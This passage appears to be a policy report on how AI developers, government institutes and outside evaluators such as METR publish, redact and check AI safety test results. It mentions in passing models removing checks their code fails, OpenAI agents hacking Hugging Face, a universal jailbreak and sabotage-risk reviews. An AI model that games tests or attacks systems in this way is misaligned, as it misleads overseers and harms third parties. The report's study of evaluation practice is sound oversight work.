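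The two approaches would work better together. A regulator could receive the full report. The public summary could include the model version, the effort put into testing, the number of trials, the uncertainty in the results, a comparison with human performance and a list of every test the developer ran, since these details would seldom help an attacker.

### How complete the reports are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about how they build, test and distribute their models. Companies could submit their own disclosures, and the researchers searched for public information about those that didn't. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies:

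| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 14 |

The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be because the researchers added harder questions and scored some companies for the first time. The score also covers topics such as training data that have little to do with safety tests, and it measures whether a company discloses information, not whether the information is true. IBM's score of 95 therefore doesn't show that its models are safer than Anthropic's. The index still shows that the companies with the most capable models left out more than half of what the researchers looked for. The scores predate SB 53, so they can't show whether the law has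 helped.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In an early dispute over compliance, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Midas could make the allegation because OpenAI had published both the framework and its rating of the model.

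### "By less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August risk report shows how a published result can be accurate and still mislead. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects its models' abilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's contribution is a plausible cause.

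In the August report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its products, but that research wasn't yet moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". When METR used Anthropic's private data, the figure came out at 1.97, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

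In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intended as an early warning.

Anthropic's statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers could not tell whether the company meant 1.97 or 1.1. The difference matters because the threshold also covers acceleration Anthropic expects. If the company had a figure close to 1.97 in August, it had little reason to expect progress to stay below 2.

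No one could measure the pace precisely enough to say whether it was above or below 2. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's public estimate for the period since October 2025 as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that one unusually large training run explains part of the rise, which would leave an underlying rate of about 1.4. If the August report had given a range and explained the method, readers could have seen how close the company might be to the threshold. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models.

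METR could make this correction only because it had the data. It reviewed the report as part of a longer investigation inside the company, described in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its argument but can't recalculate its numbers from the underlying data.

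The February report had relied on weaker evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report's conclusion about automated research came mainly from a survey of 16 employees, and that answers to such surveys are unreliable. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. Surveys can also suggest that AI has sped up progress more than it has. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimated the benefit of internal models to their work at about 12 times, although the company's overall progress has only roughly doubled. She thinks both could be right, because faster researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

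### What reporting standards add

Three recent standards address different weaknesses in published results. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, tells developers what to include when they describe a test in a model report. It began with tests for chemical and biological dangers. A developer should explain:

- which threat the test concerns
- what the tasks look like and how it scores the answers
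- how it tried to get the model's best performance
- how the model and any human comparison group did
- how it got from the scores to a conclusion about risk

Many reports omit what result would have changed the evaluator's conclusion. For the 16-person trials of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic would need to state what result would have led it to a different conclusion.

STREAM helps readers judge the tests a developer reports, but readers may not know about tests the developer leaves out. Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose preregistration in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, borrowing the practice from fields such as psychology. Evaluators set their goals, choose their methods and write a project plan before they collect data. They deposit the plan in a repository that records the date. After analyzing the data, they publish a final report that explains every departure from the plan. If a developer registers its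 tests this way, readers can compare the report with the plan and ask about any tests that are missing.

The protocol works best for an outside evaluator that hasn't yet seen the model. An in-house team can run tests for months and then register only those whose results it likes. A public plan can also reveal a test to the model's developer, though the evaluator could keep the plan private until the results come out. Carro and colleagues designed PREP-Eval mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and nothing obliges a large developer to use it.

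The third standard comes from an international network of government AI institutes, which completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members, which don't include China: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

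The network's guidance is the most practical of the three on how to run a test. The network advises evaluators to record the model version, the effort setting, whether safeguards were on, and which company served the model, because the same model can have materially different abilities depending on who serves it. It also advises them to repeat each question, report the uncertainty, keep full logs, and read some of the transcripts to catch cheating, such as a model removing a check that its code fails.

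The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns against tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The resulting prompts may only suit those questions. Evaluators should explore with a handful of questions, use perhaps 70% to 80% of the rest to improve their prompts, and save the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported result.

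But the guidance covers only existing automated tests of ability. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Anthropic's sandbox test falls outside the guidance both because it tests an agent and because it examines how that agent tends to behave. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, which was the problem with "less than a factor of 2". The network may publish advice on these subjects later, and plans to focus particularly on agents.

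Canada's institute has argued separately for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and how the evaluator ran it, with exceptions for dangerous data and jailbreaks. This division is sensible because a reader can judge the sandbox result from the number of runs and the scoring rule without seeing a password or an escape method.

### One British report and one American

On April 30, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Policy Pulse* reports that the model succeeded at 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks. It also completed a simulated break-in of a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the same attack in 3 of 10 attempts earlier that month.

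The report includes the number of attempts, a human comparison and a result that embarrassed the developer, all of which developers often leave out. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests after six hours of expert effort. But ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 6% to 51% for GPT-5.5 and 11% to 60% for Mythos Preview. The 20-hour figure for humans is an estimate rather than a measurement of people attempting the same task.

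The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a test of China's DeepSeek V4 Pro at about the same time. It gave the model 285 hacking challenges. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model so far, but about eight months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. Policymakers can easily understand a lag in months, but the figure depends on which American models CAISI compares and when their developers released them, so readers also need the underlying scores.

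The two reports reflect different priorities. The British institute tests models from leading American developers, sometimes before release, and warns about what they can do. It also publishes Inspect, software that other evaluators can use to run their own tests. CAISI uses its report to tell the US government how far behind a foreign competitor is. Both reports are useful, but neither institute has to publish every test it runs. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports of its assessments.

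### The secret American framework

That instruction reportedly came days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. In it, he told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The White House later said it would keep the framework secret. Taking part is voluntary, because an executive order can't create a licensing system without a law that authorizes it.

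The government was already influencing model releases while the group worked. An export control order shut down Anthropic's most capable models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected customers for two weeks. About 100 organizations have early access to models, but the government hasn't published how it approves these organizations. De Mooy argues that developers probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them.

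There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A test of hacking ability may contain working attacks on systems that people still use. Publishing the test could also show other governments which attacks the United States can recognize and let developers train their models on the questions. If officials announce that they have restricted a model because it is dangerous, they may make it a more attractive target for thieves.

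De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some technical details classified, but she objects to hiding the rules. For decades, the American government has published its export control thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its methods of assessment secret, so a company could work out whether the rules applied to its product. She wants the same for AI, with a public threshold for review and classified tests.

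Choosing that threshold is harder for AI than for encryption. The computing power used in training is easy to measure and known in advance, but developers can split up a training run, use more efficient methods or improve a model afterwards with little extra computing power. A threshold based on hacking ability would reflect the danger more closely, but developers couldn't be sure whether a model crossed it until they had trained and tested it, and they might hold back its performance to stay just below. De Mooy suggests using a public threshold only to decide which models need a closer look, then testing those for dangerous abilities and updating the criteria as AI changes.

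She also proposes limits on the review. If the government doesn't reach a decision in time, the developer could release the model. When the government does decide, it would have to name the legal power it was using and explain its decision in writing, and the developer could appeal. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, and prompt notice of any restriction.

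Releasing those facts would do little harm to security. Customers notice when a model disappears for 19 days, and they can't learn how to misuse it from the fact that it was restricted. The facts would help a hospital or bank decide whether to depend on a single supplier. The case for secrecy is stronger for the test questions and detailed findings, which De Mooy doesn't ask the government to publish.

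A default to release is more debatable. It stops officials from delaying a model indefinitely by doing nothing, but a dangerous model could be released because a small team ran out of time. A short extension, with a published reason, would reduce that risk without giving the government unlimited discretion.

### What China publishes

China also requires tests before release, but the public sees few of the results. Providers of public generative AI services must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. A national standard in force since November 2025 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors ask a model 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The questions focus on forbidden content, including political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes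 lists of registered services but not their scores.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has released more information about catastrophic risks. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and a separate report on its tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. The laboratory sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and found no model in the red. The report was closer to a Western risk assessment than the official content tests are, but it didn't disclose the results that companies file with regulators.

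Chinese companies' technical reports usually cover a model's abilities in much more detail than its dangers. DeepSeek did include a safety evaluation in its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025 after peer review. Few developers' system cards are peer reviewed. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so CAISI could test it without the company's cooperation, and anyone with enough computing power can check CAISI's result. But outsiders still can't find out which dangers DeepSeek tested for before release, or whether it found any it chose not to report.

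## Publishing the findings of outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can sometimes learn what a developer left out of its reports. But the evidence belongs to the developer, so the evaluator usually has to sign an agreement before seeing it. Some agreements let the developer correct mistakes and remove secrets, while others let it block publication. Readers need to know which kind of agreement applied to judge the result.

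According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims, add an independent method and supply expertise the developer lacks. A private report is enough if the developer only wants expertise, but confirming its claims to the public requires an evaluator that can publish unfavorable findings.

Outside evaluators at first had little power to publish their findings. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under NDAs, and asks people not to call them audits.

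### From contract to publication

The developer and the evaluator settle the most important terms before testing starts: the questions, the access, any payment, and what the evaluator must keep secret. Reuters saw a contract with wording that AI developers already use for some evaluators. The wording can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies often impose such terms on firms they work with, but almost everything an evaluator learns inside a developer is confidential, so the clause can let the developer block the whole report.

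On October 15, 2026, Anthropic described three levels of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out:

| Level | What the evaluator can see | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | What it needs for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly |
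| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the first level and reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR is on the third. Six of its employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists very similar categories of information as grounds for redacting METR's reports.

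Evaluators have to keep what they learn from leaking. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR needs these precautions because attackers have already targeted it. In 2026 they stole a key it used to access public models, and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

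Developers also worry that an evaluator's staff will carry secrets to a rival. One of Reuters' sources said that the companies and evaluators had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But a developer's staff may be less frank when a colleague is listening, and METR has asked developers to allow private interviews. A ban that covered whole organizations would have forced METR to give up one of its two big investigations of 2026, because it began work at Anthropic on August 12 and returned to OpenAI on August 15.

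A promise of independence matters most after the evaluator finishes a draft, when the developer reviews it and asks for changes.

### Correcting facts, removing secrets and controlling conclusions

An evaluator's draft might state that the developer trained its model for 40 days, that its monitoring system missed 12 of 50 test attacks, and that the system is therefore inadequate. If the developer replies that the logs show 10 missed attacks, the evaluator should check them and correct the number if the developer is right.

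The developer also asks the evaluator to delete the training time, which is a trade secret. Readers lose little, because the training time is irrelevant to whether the monitoring works. Finally, the developer asks the evaluator to replace "inadequate" with "improving". This is an attempt to control the conclusion, and an independent evaluator should refuse unless the evidence supports the change.

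Real disputes are often harder to classify. A developer that wants to remove the figure of 10 in 50 because attackers could use it may have a genuine concern. The evaluator can still call the system inadequate, but without the figure readers can't check that judgment. One of Reuters' sources said that information a developer considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The evaluator should at least tell readers that it removed a number, what the number measured and whether the conclusion depends on it.

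An evaluator can also check the redactions in a developer's own report, which gives readers who can't see the redacted passages a second opinion. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined five redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labeled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR thought one of those four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It thought publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm and the public wouldn't learn much more about the risk, but it had a reservation about part of one passage.

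An outside check of a report's redactions misses evidence that the developer never included. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarized. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

The August risk report said "less than a factor of 2" but left out important details. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. Anthropic could have published both the estimate and its doubt about it, since neither would have helped a competitor build a model.

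### What Anthropic and OpenAI wanted in October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed.

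Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while establishing a working relationship.

OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

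Reuters' sources were anonymous, but the companies' replies confirm part of what the sources said. Anthropic keeps a veto over new evaluators. OpenAI's reply leaves it free to redact heavily, since a company that can remove anything confidential from a text doesn't need to approve it.

A new evaluator may misread an unfamiliar system or handle secrets carelessly, which is a reason to supervise it. But the developer could deal with both problems by correcting errors and redacting secrets, without a veto over the report. The veto also applies to the evaluators least able to resist it, because a small firm hoping to reach the next level has more to lose from a dispute than METR does. It makes favorable reports hard to interpret too, since readers who see a positive review from a first-level evaluator don't know whether Anthropic blocked a negative one from someone else. Announcing every evaluation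 when it starts would solve much of this problem, because people would notice if no report appeared.

### The open letter and AEF-1

On September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on the terms evaluators need. More than 200 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had signed it when Reuters reported on it. Many signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from better terms, though others are academics with no obvious commercial interest.

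AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for every leading developer to bring in several evaluation organizations and give them the same access as its own senior risk assessors. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and could speak directly to the company's board. The company couldn't retaliate against them for unflattering findings or make any payment depend on the results.

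Developers would still have a right to redact, through a "time-limited" process restricted to protecting critical interests in:

- intellectual property
- customers' sensitive information
- individual privacy
- security
- public safety

The list includes intellectual property, and a developer can describe much of its research that way. It doesn't include embarrassment or a falling share price. The letter doesn't say who would decide whether an interest is critical.

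The time limit is also ambiguous. It most naturally means that a developer must request redactions by a certain date, so that the developer can't delay a report indefinitely. It's unclear whether the redactions also expire. An expiry date would be useful because a training method that would help rivals today may be common knowledge in a year. The evaluator could then publish the redacted evidence while people still cared about the conclusion.

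The signatories cite the Forum's standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), as an example of the terms they want. Under AEF-1, the company whose system is being tested must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose relevant potential conflicts of interest, and answers a checklist about them. It must also publish a disclosure policy, as Transluce has done. METR and SecureBio were also early adopters of AEF-1.

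AEF-1 is voluntary. When an evaluator adopts it, readers can compare the evaluator's conduct with its promises, but a developer that dislikes the terms can hire another evaluator.

### Two METR reports compared

Two investigations from 2026 show what these terms mean in practice. In August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

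| | OpenAI report, August | Anthropic report, November |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the company | Six days over three visits | Eleven weeks |
| Team | Three investigators | The equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
| What the company could redact | Any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work | Any non-public information except METR's overall conclusions about risk and whether they relied on redacted evidence |
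| What it redacted | Some figures, and direct quotations of the models' reasoning beyond a limit of 30 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Payment | None, apart from about $400,000 in free use of models | None, apart from free use of models |

The companies had similar formal powers but used them very differently, partly because the evaluators studied different subjects. An account of what agents did during one week contains fewer commercial secrets than a study of how a company improves its models. Evaluators who see more secrets also usually have to leave more of them out, and the Anthropic team spent far longer inside the company, about 27 weeks of one person's work compared with 18 days for the three investigators on OpenAI's premises.

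### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. They wrote a private report that raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August to answer those questions and let them run more experiments. In a second private report, they noted that the transcripts were still incomplete, so OpenAI provided a fuller set during another two-day visit in mid-August. The investigators published their findings on August 26, ten days after that visit ended.

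If the contract had ended after the first visit, the evaluators would have had to rely on incomplete data or publish much less. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it could have refused. A better contract would give evaluators the right to request missing records and return to examine them.

OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions, mostly about events from July 7 to July 13. The investigators didn't examine related incidents during training, how OpenAI investigated the attack or whether its planned repairs would work. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. Even within the agreed scope, they had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes.

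On the first page, the investigators state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This means that they described every important redaction in the text, not that there were none. For example, their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, so readers can see which words came from a model.

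A reader can infer from the statement that, at least in the investigators' judgment, no hidden redaction undermines the conclusions. The statement covers only what OpenAI removed from their draft, not records OpenAI never supplied or questions outside the investigation's scope, so it can't support a claim that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

It also doesn't cover changes in wording. The investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Some of those edits may have made the report more accurate, but emphasis affects what readers remember, and only someone with both drafts could tell whether the edits made the findings seem less serious. Evaluators could publish a short list of the substantial changes a developer requested, with the reason for accepting each one.

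### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

For the November assessment, Anthropic provided METR with scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and time with two of its leading researchers on the subject. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the team and its methods.

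Anthropic's published documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's access let it include newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, so its estimate from the same benchmark index was 1.9 times. An outsider with only public information would have missed that difference.

METR then sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to METR's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included the analysis of possible bottlenecks (shortages of data, computing power or ideas that could slow progress). METR could publish its conclusion that it hadn't found a serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, but readers can't see which ones it considered most likely or why it ruled them out.

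The statement at the front of this report is much longer than the one in August. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces it in German. METR explains that it could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that those conclusions depend on evidence Anthropic removed. It lists in a table the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledges that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. METR concludes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than they should for questions this important.

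A reader can infer from this that the conclusions are METR's own and rest partly on unpublished evidence. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that a stronger case exists than the one it could publish. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers are unsure how to combine it.

The published ranges support this more cautious reading. The benchmark scores alone put the acceleration between 1.5 and 2.8 times. After considering all the evidence, METR estimated about 2, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Even with the hidden evidence, METR could not give a narrower range than the benchmark did. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

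The report is therefore good evidence that informed outsiders believe Anthropic has sped up considerably. It is weaker evidence for any particular estimate of the speedup, and readers who distrust METR have few other sources to consult.

### Anthropic's reasons for redacting

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would expose commercially sensitive information and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the arguments.

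The safety argument for redaction is reasonable, because if one research method has doubled a company's pace, publishing it could double everyone's. But the same argument would justify hiding almost anything that makes Anthropic successful, and Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would be dangerous in competitors' hands and how much would only be useful to them.

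The two reasons have different consequences for whom Anthropic should tell. Giving the full report to a government body that doesn't build AI models wouldn't speed up other developers, provided the body kept it secret. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it. A second evaluator could also read it under an NDA and publish whether it agreed with METR. Either option would let someone check the conclusions without making the full report public.

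McCandlish said the assessment was separate from Anthropic's new program of embedded evaluators, which has different rules. Under that program, Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly. METR's next report will show how narrow the redactions are in practice. Data on the pace of research don't obviously count as customer data, privileged information or model architecture, so if Anthropic redacts them again, METR should ask which category covers them.

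### The power to withhold future access

A developer can influence a report without editing it, because an evaluator that wants to examine its next model has a reason to avoid offending the developer. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organization Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

The August report contains unusually direct evidence of this pressure. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It says these considerations affected its judgment during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive findings. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the footnote doesn't identify which decisions were affected, so readers can't correct for the influence.

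METR has still published findings that developers probably didn't welcome. In May 2026, it concluded that the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic nevertheless let METR begin the longer investigation in August, then gave it employee-level access. This is some evidence against retaliation, but it offers little reassurance to less well-known evaluators, whose exclusion would attract little attention.

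Money is a smaller problem for METR than access. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It accepts free use of their models, including for research unrelated to the company concerned. But the $400,000 worth it used in the OpenAI investigation is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million donors committed to METR over six months in 2026, so it could replace that free use much more easily than it could replace OpenAI's transcripts.

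Other evaluators may need a different source of funding. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the initial money. A single company would find it harder to punish an evaluator by cutting off its income. But the developers would still pay as a group, and each could refuse to give an evaluator access. Only a contract that guarantees access for several years, or a law that requires it, would remove the threat of refusal.

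### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AEF-1 standard would let evaluators with serious conflicts of interest call themselves independent. Most of his objections concern gaps between the standard's general duty to disclose conflicts and the specific questions in its checklist.

The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman notes that someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. But the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

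Bak-Coleman's most striking example is METR's November assessment, which included an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, but the checklist question is too narrow to cover job talks. METR did disclose the talks, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures. Disclosure doesn't settle whether someone in that position should work on the evaluation at all.

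AEF-1's rule against organizational and financial control applies only to the "system provider", the company whose system the evaluator is testing. As Bak-Coleman points out, this wording doesn't forbid OpenAI from controlling an evaluator of Anthropic. A separate clause requires the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding, so readers should at least learn of it.

This could matter for Goodfire, an AI company that OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds those shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but wouldn't stop the evaluation. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small shareholding probably wouldn't give it any, but a ban on control by competitors wouldn't burden honest evaluators.

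**Family, friends and colleagues.** Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister, then evaluates the company. He says no specific question in the checklist would catch this. The standard's general clause does require evaluators to disclose potential conflicts that are "relevant to the evaluation", and a sister's shares seem to qualify. But people filling in a form tend to answer the questions in front of them, so adding one about close relationships would help.

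He also objects that AEF-1 can't address a developer's power to decide whether an evaluator is invited back. The clauses on control and employment don't cover this, because a developer can influence an evaluator without owning it or employing anyone there. An evaluator could disclose the pressure under the general clause, much as METR did in its footnote. But every evaluator that hopes to return has this conflict, and disclosing it doesn't remove it.

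His last objection is that evaluators' donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The rule against control by the system provider doesn't cover a donor who only owns shares in the provider. METR names many of its donors, but some of its money comes through pooled funds, which makes the original donors harder to identify. A donor with shares might want a favorable report, or might care more about safety than the share price. Evaluators could ask large donors about such holdings and publish the answers.

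Because of these gaps, a completed AEF-1 checklist is a starting point for checking independence. The gaps don't show that any of the evaluations he criticizes reached a wrong conclusion. The Forum could close most of the gaps by adding a few questions and a rule on when people must step aside.

### What the White House Accord leaves open

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump and leading AI executives signed on September 29, 2026, makes independent evaluation one of four safety measures. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which doesn't make it legally binding, and Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how companies should conduct the reviews.

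Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so they will choose their auditors before those standards are final.

An auditor normally checks a company against an agreed standard. METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic instead addressed questions negotiated for each investigation. This approach suits a new kind of incident but makes companies hard to compare. The accord could produce more consistent results if all six auditors used the same standards, but it doesn't settle who approves the choice of auditor, what the auditor may see, or whether the public will see the findings. The EU has made more progress on auditors' qualifications. The European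 Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on the subject.

Companies signing contracts in December can settle some of this themselves by letting the auditor publish its conclusions without their approval, describe every important redaction and come back to request missing records. They should also agree to revise the contract once the January standards appear, or the auditor may spend its first year checking the wrong things.

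## Securing credit and priority for informal publications

Researchers who publish on a blog or as a preprint usually have no contract that settles whose name goes on the work and when it comes out, as an auditor might, so they need another way to show what they found and when. The best way depends on the kind of credit they want. Other researchers decide who gets scientific credit, vendors decide who reported a vulnerability first, and patent offices decide whose application has priority. Someone who blogs about a new defense may get scientific credit for it but lose the right to patent it in Europe.

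| Claim | Who decides | What usually counts | What a blog post does for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific credit | Other researchers, reviewers and editors | The first public account that others can check | Can establish it, if people notice and cite the post |
| Credit for reporting a vulnerability | The vendor | The first report that the vendor can reproduce | Little, and it may break the bounty's rules |
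| Patent priority | Patent offices and courts | The first application | Gives no priority, and may end the right to a patent |

### What a date proves

arXiv, the preprint server that most AI researchers use, records when an author submits a paper and keeps every version. An author can revise the paper later, but readers can still open the first version and see what it claimed. Volunteer moderators check that a paper is of scholarly interest without reviewing it, so the date shows that the authors made a claim by then, whether or not it was right.

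A post on a forum or mailing list has a date that its author didn't choose, and replies show that other people had read the idea. Mailing lists are stronger evidence of priority than most forums because every subscriber receives a copy that the author can't edit.

A blog's owner controls both the text and the date, so a skeptic has little reason to trust either. Saving the page to the Internet Archive on the day of publication mostly solves this, because the archive keeps its own dated copy. A reliable date shows only that the author had published the idea by then, not that they had it first.

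### How conferences treat work without peer review

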